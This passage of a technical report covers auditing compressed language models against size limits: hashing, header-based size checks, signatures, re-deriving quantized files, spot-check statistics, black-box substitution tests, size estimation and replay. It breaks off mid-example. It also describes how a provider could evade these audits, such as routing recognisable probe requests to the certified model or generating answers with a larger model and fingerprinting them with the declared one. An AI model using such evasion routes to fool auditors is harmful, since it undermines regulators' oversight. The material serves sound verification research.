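Even a tiny component can affect a model's performance. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested two volunteers' conversions of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B that lacked a chat template, so the software used a generic one. The conversions solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming problems with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the right one.

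The auditor should open the files on an isolated machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a since-fixed flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that let the program read and write memory it should not have accessed.

### Hashes

The auditor then computes a hash of each file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that checks models before a program loads them, compares the file's size with the recorded size before computing the hash.

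*Caleta* (2026) points out that a matching hash proves that two files are identical, so it is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. If the file and its hash come from the same server, an intruder who can replace one can replace both. The auditor can avoid this problem by computing the hash from the submitted file and printing it in the certificate. Anyone can then check whether a file is the certified one.

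### Recomputing the size

An auditor can use the file's header to check the declared size without running the model. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the header's length, and the header lists the type, shape and position of every tensor (Docs.rs). One tensor in Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* has 768 × 2,304 numbers of 32 bits each, so it should take up 7,077,888 bytes, which matches the distance between its start and end positions. The same page lists 176,247,271,424 parameters of 16 bits for BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, and a total of 352,494,542,848 bytes, which is exactly two bytes per parameter.

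Some numbers in a model file are not parameters. The header of GPT-NeoX 20B lists 20.55 billion 16-bit numbers and another 184,549,376 of 8 bits. The second figure equals 44 × 2,048 × 2,048, which matches the model's 44 layers and its maximum input of 2,048 tokens. The 8-bit numbers are almost certainly fixed tables that mark which earlier tokens each token can attend to, so they count towards a limit on bytes but not a limit on parameters. In a quantized file, counting entries can instead understate the number of parameters. The number types on Hugging Face's page all take at least 8 bits, so a developer who uses them has to pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, and a simple count of the entries would give half the true number of weights.

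GGUF headers give each tensor's type and starting position but not its length in bytes, so the auditor has to know how many bytes each type uses to calculate it. The common Q4_K format stores weights in blocks of 256 that take up 144 bytes each, or 4.5 bits per weight. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 blocks and takes up 9,437,184 bytes. By default, each tensor starts at a multiple of 32 bytes, which leaves gaps of at most 31 bytes. In a file with 434 tensors, the gaps total at most about 13 kilobytes. If the data after the header exceeds the sum of the calculated tensor lengths by more than that, the file contains something that the header does not account for.

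This calculation can also reveal misleading labels. Patodiya found that files of Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B labelled as 2-bit and 3-bit actually use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. The model's matrices have rows of 896 weights, which do not divide evenly into blocks of 256, so the program stored many of the matrices in 4-bit formats.

### Running the model offline

Next, the auditor disconnects the machine from the network and runs the model on a fixed set of prompts. If the model fails or its answers get worse, it depends on something not on the list, such as an online database.

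The declaration could include the expected answers, because a model can reproduce them exactly if its settings, hardware and software stay the same. Patodiya had each model always choose the most probable token, then repeated the test on a second computer with the same graphics card and software. All 225 answers from 15 files were identical to the last byte. But when Patodiya ran five broken files on both Nvidia and Apple chips, each file gave different output on each type.

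Peak memory also has to be measured on a fixed workload. Turing Pi, which makes small computers, measured it for 16 combinations of model and precision, with the same prompt processing, answer length, thread count and storage. An auditor would take the text length and the number of simultaneous users from the wording of the limit. A model can run with part of its file on disk, so the auditor should have the operating system enforce the memory limit during the test, as Stepanek did, and see whether the model still runs.

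### What a signature proves

Many publishers now sign their models. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's directory, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. With Sigstore, a widely used signing system, the publisher logs in to an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs, and records the signature in a public log (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026). IBM's *Signature verification* describes the check for its Granite models. The check confirms that nobody has added, removed or changed a file and that the signer used a particular IBM address.

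NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to check signatures by hand when their servers download a model.

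A valid signature proves who released the files and that they have not changed since, but not that a compressed file comes from the original model that someone tested. The person who compresses a downloadable model is usually not its developer, and can sign an unfaithful copy as easily as a faithful one. The OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, hopes to add details such as training data, hardware and compliance to its signature format, but signing a claim of compliance would not prove that it is true.

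### Rebuilding 4-bit files

To test whether a compressed file comes from its declared source, the auditor can repeat the compression and compare the results, which is called re-derivation. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often outsiders have enough information to do this. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They read the header of one file from each of the 198 that had a GGUF weight file, and searched all the model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models.

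| What an outsider could find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration file, if the original developer's repository counts | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must contain the original weights | 111 |
| Release of the quantization program, on the model card | 19 |
| Full build environment (compiler, processor type, arithmetic settings) | 0 |
| Everything needed for re-derivation | 0 |

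Some of these files may still be reproducible despite the result in the last row, because the study measured what publishers record, and an auditor can sometimes work out what they left out. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no header could have passed that part of the test. (Its "quantization version" field gives the version of the quantization format, not of the program that did the rounding.)

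Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each repository contained the full-precision weights and the calibration file, and its card named the program release. The eight files tested were a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B and of three sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows how many they reproduced exactly on x86 processors, which most servers use, and on arm64 processors, which Apple uses.

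| Information used | x86 | arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it refers to | 1 | 1 |
| Also the number format of each tensor | 7 | 2 |
| Also one compiler setting | 7 | 5 |

The information on the card was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had departed from the program's standard recipe by storing 75 to 100 tensors in other formats. The card omits the list of these formats, but any auditor can read it in the header of the released file. On x86, adding this list to the card's information was enough to reproduce the files. At least three of the 198 files in the survey are therefore reproducible from public information, but the total is unknown.

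The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. It can round only the final result, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.00880. When two possible scales for a block are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the quantization program picks, and then some of the block's codes change.

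Compilers for arm64 combine the two steps by default, while the x86 build in the trial kept them separate. To isolate the effect, Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats on both processor types. With default settings, only the 8-bit files matched across processors. When they told the compiler to keep the steps separate, all four formats matched. The setting raised the 4-bit model's perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 percent, which is within the measurement error. Because this increase is negligible, llama.cpp should make the setting its default. It had not done so by September 2026.

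On arm64, two of the 8-bit files still differed from the originals in one tensor each, where blocks of zeros had different codes but the same values. The 4-bit file of Qwen2.5 7B did not match on either processor. Its publisher had used an older release, which adapts the program to the computer that compiles it. The best of six rebuilds matched 170 of 339 tensors.

The calibration file has to come from the publisher. This file, called an importance matrix in llama.cpp, records how strongly a sample of text activates different parts of the model. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same weights and text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000, but the differences changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tensors.

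### A manifest for compressed models

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the result.

| Part of the manifest | What it should fix |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Hash of the full-precision file |
| Recipe | Number format of every tensor, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" is not enough |
| Calibration data | Hash of the exact calibration file, which the publisher also has to supply |
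| Environment | Program release, compiler, processor type and arithmetic setting |
| Other components | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and post signed results in a public log from which nobody can delete entries. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a mismatch, and users can read the results without rebuilding the model. If the limit is on size, the manifest should also give the released file's hash, parameter count and size in bytes.

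Existing standards cover parts of this. One draft for AI models records hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the quantization program. But an auditor with a different computer cannot use the program's hash to work out how to build an equivalent program. The draft also does not require the calibration file. Among publishers, IBM documents its process unusually well. Its public *gguf* repository contains the automated steps that convert, test and publish its Granite models.

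Rebuilders also have to decide what counts as a match. Patodiya compared each tensor's type, shape and bytes, and ignored metadata and tensor order. An earlier version of the check hashed the tensors in file order and reported every rebuild as different. Whole-file hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. For example, llama.cpp writes the calibration file's location on the publisher's computer into the compressed file.

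### Limits of re-derivation

Re-derivation tests only the declared step. If the source weights are flawed or malicious, a faithful compression preserves the problem, and the rebuilt file still matches perfectly. The manifest shows which calibration file the publisher used, but not whether it was a sensible choice.

An exact match does not mean that the model works. Patodiya tested 305 programming model files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 problems. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched once the rebuild used the same formats. The publisher had rounded the models correctly but without calibration. Calibration raised the number of problems solved by the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B from 0 to between 106 and 113. An auditor should therefore also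 run a short test of ability, such as Patodiya's, which has 15 tasks and takes about 30 seconds per file.

It is also easy to misdiagnose a failure. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another publisher's calibrated versions and wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective. The comparison is meaningful only if the rebuild follows the declared recipe.

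In these trials the method worked only for one program's rounding on ordinary processors, and the largest model with an exactly matching file was Qwen2.5 7B. GPTQ and other methods that run on graphics chips may not give identical results twice. For distillation or quantization-aware training, an auditor would have to repeat the training. For one of the Minitron models, that would take more than 30,000 chip-hours and would probably still not give an identical file. Hardware attestation may be the only option in such cases. The auditor also needs the original weights, so a company that keeps them secret would have to let the auditor work on its premises.

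A pure size limit doesn't require re-deriving the compressed file from the original model, because a 35 GB file is within a 40 GB limit wherever it came from. Re-derivation matters when the certificate relies on facts about the original model, such as its safety test results or training compute. Aguirre's cap on total computation is an example, because all the compute used to train the original model also counts toward a quantized version's total. Safety test results carry over less well, so it is usually better to test the compressed file directly.

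### Spot checks

An auditor who cannot rebuild a whole file can rebuild a random sample of its blocks. Suppose that a fraction f of the blocks differ from an honest compression. A randomly chosen block is then unaltered with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices all miss the altered blocks with probability

(1 − f)^k

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, so

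k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

| Fraction altered | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula does not depend on the file's size. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese and colleagues, applies the same rule to files on a remote server and reports that checking 460 random blocks out of a million detects 1 percent corruption with over 99 percent probability. The auditor must choose the blocks at random after the developer submits the file's hash, so that the developer cannot prepare for the check.

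Spot checks work badly when few blocks are altered. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. Liu and Tsai calculate that if 100 of them were altered, it would take about 810,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They recommend rebuilding the whole file wherever possible, which seems right because rounding a model takes much less compute than training one.

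The rule is more useful for checking many files than for one. If an auditor fully checks 299 randomly chosen certified models from a large registry and all of them pass, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the registry's certified models exceed their limits. Patodiya made a similar calculation for the Ollama files that had passed the 15-task test. None of the 56 files chosen at random was broken, so by the simple formula at most about 5 percent of all the files that passed are broken. Patodiya gives a more cautious limit of 9.9 percent, because the sample was drawn separately from ten groups of models and the calculation counts as a failure one file that the library had since replaced.

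## Testing a served model from outside

A company could pass an audit of its 35 GB model file, which has 4-bit weights, and still answer customers with the 140 GB original. An auditor with no more access than a customer can send requests, read the answers, time them and see the price. An auditor who also has the certified file can run it on the same requests and compare the answers.

Under a size limit, a provider gains by serving a larger model than it advertises. Most research on comparing served models with advertised ones concerns the opposite fraud, serving a cheaper model to save money. Tests for any difference between the two models should detect both frauds, but the published detection rates are mostly for cheaper substitutes.

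### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single mismatched answer therefore proves nothing, and the auditor has to compare many answers:

1. Send a set of prompts to the service, several times each.
2. Run the declared model on the same prompts with the same settings, to get reference answers.
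3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Find out how large this difference gets by chance when both sets come from the declared model, and set a threshold that chance exceeds only, say, 5 percent of the time. This is the false-alarm rate.
5. Flag the service if the difference exceeds the threshold. The detection rate, or power, is the probability that the test flags a service that really uses another model.

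Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this test for language models. Their best measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

difference = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the declared model answers a question with "42" 80 percent of the time and "37" otherwise, while the served model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the declared model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the served model match with probability 0.5, and one from each match with probability 0.5. The difference between the models is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For identical models it would be zero, apart from chance variation.

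Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against models they had quantized or watermarked. It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

A test in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one of four Llama models. It flagged 11 as different from the model Meta published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test's false-alarm rate was 1 percent, so chance alone would produce fewer than one flag on average across 31 endpoints. Some endpoints differed from Meta's model as much as another model would.

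This does not show that 11 endpoints used smaller models. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but in the published example their answers were mainly less varied, which a different sampling setting could explain. A pass is also weak evidence. Together AI, which disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which Gao and colleagues disclose.)

### Allowing for honest differences

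Honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repetition or add hidden instructions, usually without documenting these choices. Numerical differences between software can also change answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider. The same test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually about 5 percent, which is roughly the rate that false alarms alone would produce.

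The auditor must therefore check whether the answers fit any legitimate way of running the declared model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. A legitimate change in settings, such as temperature, shifts all the answers in a similar way, while partial substitution adds a few very odd ones. The method uses the declared model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is compared with what that model would typically write. It then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

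Mei and colleagues set the threshold by running each declared model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest number of odd answers that any configuration produced. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was five out of 200. If a provider sends 10 percent of 200 requests to another model, about 20 answers come from that model, and the test flags the service only if at least six of the 200 answers look odd.

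The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest endpoints. The table gives detection rates, in percent, for several substitutes at 10 percent substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Declared model | Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 | Long, 200 | Long, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | 33 | 62 | 69 | 93 |
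| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | 42 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The third row is the most relevant to a size limit, because the substitute has more total parameters than the declared model. This substitution would violate a cap of 30 billion parameters, and a few hundred requests would usually reveal it. The second row shows a serious failure, because the test missed the same old model at one provider that it usually caught at another, and sending more requests did not help.

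An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Under the same conditions for short answers, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the previous release when it was substituted at a rate of 10 percent.

### How many requests an audit needs

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduced IRIS, which prompts a service for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. IRIS trains a classifier on answers from the declared model and from likely substitutes, then checks for "tells", answers that the declared model would hardly ever give.

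If a provider substitutes a fraction ε of requests and a substituted answer is a tell with probability q, each request reveals the substitution with probability εq. The rule for spot checks of a file's blocks applies here too, with εq in place of the fraction altered. To keep the probability of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs m requests, where

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the provider substitutes 10 percent of requests, a substituted answer has a 30 percent chance of being a tell, and δ = 5 percent, then m = 3.00 / 0.03, or about 100 requests. If the provider substituted every request, ten would be enough. At 1 percent substitution, the auditor would need about 1,000.

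The formula assumes that one tell is enough to flag a service, so honest services must almost never produce any. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent over 100 requests, the declared model may give a tell at most once in 2,000 answers. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,000 reference answers with no tells. If the declared model gives tells more often than that, the auditor has to look for an excess of them, and the number of requests needed then grows as 1/ε², so halving the substituted fraction ε quadruples it.

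In practice, detection rates were lower than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from 17 commercial and open models and tested each mixture with 80 requests. IRIS detected 30 percent of cases at 10 percent substitution and 85 percent at 30 percent, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart because the two models were close relatives or the declared model's answers were not distinctive enough. In another trial, IRIS set the number of requests automatically to reach 90 percent detection at 30 percent substitution. It reached that target for only 18 percent of pairs, apparently because it had too few reference answers.

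*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while GPT-4o gave 42, 37, 57 and other numbers. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models and compared how often each answer occurred. With all 40 question-language pairs, a threshold that wrongly rejects 7.3 percent of genuine models also wrongly accepts 7.3 percent of false ones. With eight pairs, or about 120 requests, both rates are 10.6 percent.

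These fingerprints are cheap enough for routine screening, but their error rate is too high to base a penalty on. A regulator that tested 1,000 honest services would wrongly accuse about 73 of them. The figures also assume that the provider replaces the model on every request. The same model can also look different at different providers. In ten of 34 comparisons, two providers' versions of the same model were farther apart than the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights or permitted quantization could explain such differences.

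A provider that expects an audit could also try to evade these tests by recognizing requests for random strings and sending only those to the certified model. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests, a simple filter still caught three of the four versions. API-TAIL is less vulnerable to this evasion because it uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics.

### Detecting a change of precision

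The 35 GB and 140 GB models in the opening example are the same network at 4 and 16 bits per weight. Serving the 16-bit version in place of the 4-bit one is the most natural way to cheat on a size limit for compressed models, and outside tests are least reliable at detecting it.

API-TAIL is unsuitable for this purpose because it counts 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the declared model as legitimate. A provider that certified a 4-bit model and served the 16-bit original would probably pass. On short answers, the test flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights at most 1.3 percent of the time.

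IRIS can detect a precision change in some cases. Zhang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three small Qwen3 models by asking for 16 random bits. The 4-bit version could be identified from 35 percent of its answers at 0.6 billion parameters, 74 percent at 1.7 billion and 100 percent at 4 billion. At 10 percent substitution, the formula gives 86 requests for the smallest model and 30 for the largest. Detection depends heavily on the question. When they asked the smallest model for one number from 1 to 100, the classifier could not tell the two versions apart once it ignored the length and format of the answers.

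The evidence for large models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared commercial endpoints that declared different precisions for the same model. With eight answers, IRIS perfectly separated the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3 235B, but it did only somewhat better than guessing on the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of DeepSeek V3.2. Each pair also came from two different providers, so something other than precision may explain even the perfect separation. In the controlled tests, the declared model was the 16-bit one, whereas an auditor enforcing a size limit would usually be checking a model declared as compressed. This difference matters because IRIS's detection rates can depend on which of the two models is declared.

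### Estimating size from outside

A flagged service differs from the declared model, but it could be larger, smaller or the same size with different settings. The auditor needs to estimate its size to find out whether it exceeds a cap on parameters.

One way to estimate a served model's size is to measure how much it knows, since facts take up space in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and Li uses this relation to estimate a model's size from its score. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90 percent range extended about 3.2-fold in either direction. For mixture-of-experts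 models, the score followed total parameters more closely than active ones, as a test for a cap on total size requires.

Small changes in the score have large effects on the estimate. If refusals lower a model's score by five points, its estimated size halves. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals rather than a smaller model. Reasoning can also raise the estimate, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score rose by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by twelve.

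*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it continues fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. For 19 ordinary models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound. The bound held for all 16 models tested, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion. The method assumes that the provider isn't trying to hide the size, for example by training the model to forget these texts.

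The two methods can disagree. For one of OpenAI's mini models, Nikolić reports a lower bound of 12 billion parameters, while Li estimates 137 billion. Both could be correct, since a lower bound can be far below the true size. But from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate fell by more than half while Nikolić's bound rose.

Speed and price are older clues to a served model's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used them to guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, and called its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain". Li puts the uncertainty of such methods at a factor of two or more, because speed also depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server handles together. A provider that wants its model to look small can run it on more chips or charge less. Some other methods need the full list of token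 probabilities, but Nikolić notes that most commercial services do not reveal it.

### What an auditor can refute

An auditor can refute the claim that a service runs the certified model if the answers fit none of the legitimate ways to run it. Passing the test does not confirm the claim. If 100 requests show no sign of substitution, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the provider used a substitute model for less than about 10 percent of them, but only if the test would detect at least 30 percent of the substitute's answers. The result also doesn't cover other customers, because the provider may recognize the auditor's account and treat it differently.

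The auditor can detect only large violations of a cap on total parameters. Given Li's error range, the estimate would have to be more than about three times the cap, and the auditor would have to rule out help from reasoning or a search tool. A low estimate doesn't confirm that the model meets the cap, since refusals or a mixture-of-experts design can make a large model look small.

An estimate of parameter count cannot reveal a breach of a limit on stored bytes if the provider cheats by serving the same model at higher precision. Both versions in the opening example have 70 billion parameters. The auditor would have to rely on a test such as IRIS to detect the change, and a failure to detect it would not show that the provider had served the 4-bit file. The auditor also cannot confirm compliance with a limit on peak memory, because memory use depends partly on how many other customers the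 server is handling.

Limits on inference compute are the hardest to check from outside. Speculative decoding changes the number of operations but not the distribution of answers, so comparing answers cannot detect it. Hidden reasoning is also difficult to measure. Bruckner found flagship chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer and showed no reasoning. Those figures came from the services' own token counts, and an auditor who saw only the answer would not have known about the other tokens.

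## Replay, cryptographic proof and attested hardware

A cooperating provider can give an auditor much better evidence than the model's answers alone. It can keep records that let the auditor re-run the computation, attach a cryptographic proof to an answer, or use hardware that signs a statement of what it loaded. Each method can link an output to a particular model, which tests run with only a customer's access can't do reliably.

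### Re-running recorded answers

Replay has four steps:

1. For every request, the provider records the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.
2. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, and sends that hash to the auditor. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Any later change to a record would change the final hash.
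3. The auditor picks some records at random. The provider hands them over with the hashes that connect each one to the final hash, about 20 per record if there are a million records.
4. The auditor runs the declared model on the recorded prompts and compares the results with the recorded answers.

As with spot checks of a file, the auditor must choose which records to check only after the provider has sent the hash. The records must also match what customers received. A company could answer customers with its 140 GB model and record the output of the certified 35 GB one. To catch this, the auditor can send requests as an ordinary customer and later ask for the records of those requests.

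Many providers don't yet keep such records. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are the only kind of proof available in production, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log requests by default.

### Why honest runs differ

Two honest runs of the same model with the same seed can give different answers, because a computer rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

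A graphics chip splits long sums among many parallel units, and the software chooses the split based on the size of the matrices. That size depends on how many requests the server handles together, so another user's request can change the last digits of a result. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

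Stored results from earlier requests can also make repeated runs differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that when the server did not reuse these results, repeated runs matched in every token and probability in all ten configurations tested. With llama.cpp's default settings, repeated runs of a 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B differed in 20 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on task order. Restoring the stored results to their earlier state made the runs repeatable, so a replay record should include that state.

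### Approximate replay

Karvonen and colleagues allow for rounding by measuring how far a recorded token is from the one the auditor's computer would have picked. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that most servers choose a token by adding a random number, generated from the seed, to each token's score and picking the highest total.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.6, and the seed generates random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9 for them. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the server picks the second token. The auditor's computer adds the same random numbers, but rounding might change its totals to 5.19 and 5.52. The second token still has the higher total. If the record contained the first token instead, Token-DiFR would give it a divergence of 5.52 − 5.19 = 0.33. The auditor averages the divergences over hundreds of tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

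The replay is often three to five times as fast as the original run because the auditor's computer can process the prompt and the finished answer together instead of generating the answer token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which equals the probability that a random batch of tokens from a cheating provider scores higher than a random honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The researchers used a stricter version that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of a 16-bit model with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the KV cache, which is a subtler change.

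These results depend on which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues counted runs of Qwen3 30B on two types of Nvidia chip as honest, the test needed a few thousand tokens to detect 4-bit quantization and could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. They excluded runs of the same model in different software because the change in software altered its output about as much as the 8-bit cache did. A regulator would have to make the same kind of decision and publish a list of approved software.

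The provider can also save some of the model's internal activations for comparison. Storing thousands of activations per token would take too much space, so both sides multiply them by the same random matrix to get a short fingerprint that roughly preserves distances. With these fingerprints, two output tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999.

However, fingerprints are much weaker evidence under a size limit, because they show that the declared model processed the text but not that it wrote it. A provider could have its 140 GB model write the answer and then run the finished text through the certified 35 GB model to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues consider this unattractive because a provider that cheats to save money would still have to run the expensive model. That reasoning doesn't apply under a size limit, where the declared model is the cheaper one to run. Token-DiFR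 should detect the substitution, since the larger model's tokens would often differ from those the smaller model picks with the same seed.

The declared model was the 16-bit one, as in the controlled tests of IRIS. Honest runs of a 4-bit model can vary more, which would make cheating harder to distinguish from honest use.

### Exact replay

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that an auditor re-running a workload need not tolerate any difference in the results. Cankaya works at MIRI, whose draft treaty relies on re-running declared workloads. In tests with unmodified serving software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs under the same conditions usually matched to the last bit. Variation between ordinary runs came from changes in conditions rather than chance.

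The provider has to record five things:

- the exact type of chip;
- the model's weights in the format it serves;
- how it divides the model among chips;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines;
- the number of requests in the batch at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per step. The auditor does not need the other customers' texts, because their content did not affect the result. If the server processes some prompts while generating answers to others, the provider must also record each request's stage and length. The auditor also needs the seed and sampling settings.

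Cankaya found one source of real randomness in routines that let parallel units add their results to a total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. In the tests, only certain routines for integer-quantized models did this. They made Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 4-bit experts, impossible to reproduce. Qwen3 8B quantized with GPTQ was reproducible with one routine but not with another. Compressed models are therefore the most likely to fail to reproduce, and a certificate for such a model should name an approved routine.

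An auditor can work without the provider's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. For the attention part of Qwen3 4B, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values tested. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips, and on Nvidia's Hopper chips it can't predict some proprietary routines that the software occasionally uses for texts under 250 tokens.

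By the rule for spot checks, 3,200 random records are enough for a 96 percent chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however many there are. If each record has 6,000 tokens and the model has 100 billion active parameters, re-running them takes

2 × 10^11 × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if imitating the rounding takes ten times as much work, and expects it to take at least that much.

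### How a cryptographic proof works

Replay requires the auditor to have the weights or to work on a computer that has them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main parts.

The provider first commits to the weights, for example with a Merkle tree, and publishes the short commitment. It then runs the model and writes the whole calculation as equations between integers modulo a large prime. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, it proves that each input-output pair is in a fixed table.

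Most of the remaining work consists of long sums, which many systems prove with a procedure called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that four hidden numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 5, add up to 11. They are the values of

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 5x.
2. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. The auditor then picks a random x, say 4, where the expression equals 23.
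3. The provider sends g(4, y), which is 9 + 5y. The auditor checks that 9 + 14 = 23 and picks a random y, say 7, where the expression equals 44.
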